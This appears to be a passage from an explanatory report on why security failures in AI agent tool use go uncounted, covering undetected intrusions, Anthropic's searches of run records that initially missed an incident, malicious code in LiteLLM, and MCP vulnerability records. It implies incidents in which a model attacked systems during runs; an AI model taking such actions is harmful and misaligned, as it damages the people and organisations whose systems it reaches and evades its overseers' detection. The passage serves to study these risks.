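Failures can go unreported because nobody notices them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't detected the intrusions, and Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the fourth incident. Researchers discovered the malicious code in LiteLLM partly because a bug in it sometimes made computers stop responding. Without that bug, the attack might have lasted longer than 40 minutes.

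Public vulnerability records have similar gaps. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 records and found that, as of February 2026, 24 concerned MCP. Most were rated high or critical. Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities in one month of testing, so the low number of records is a poor guide to how many faults existed. The GitHub leak was a demonstration and doesn't establish that anyone has stolen data this way.

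Nobody counts the tool calls that end without trouble. Download figures for MCP's software kits can't be used to estimate that number, because one download may serve no calls or millions. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Dividing the four known incidents by that number wouldn't give a useful estimate of risk, because the records include many tests in which the model had no reason to attack anything.
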